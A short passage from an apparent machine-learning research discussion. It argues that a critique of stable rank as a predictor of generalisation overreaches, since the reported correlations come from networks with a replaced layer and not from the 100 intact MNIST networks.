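Even among normally trained networks, the correlation between stable rank and generalisation is reliable only when the training recipe stays fixed. In Mehendale and Chopra's grokking experiments, changing one constant in AdamW altered the final stable rank without affecting test accuracy.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that measures of this kind are unrelated to performance, but their experiments don't support so broad a claim. Their 100 MNIST networks share one architecture and one training recipe, and their test accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, so there is some variation to predict. However, the correlations they report for stable rank come from networks with a replaced layer. Comparing the stable ranks of the 100 intact networks with their test accuracies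 would directly test whether stable rank predicts generalisation in intact networks, which their critique does not rule out.
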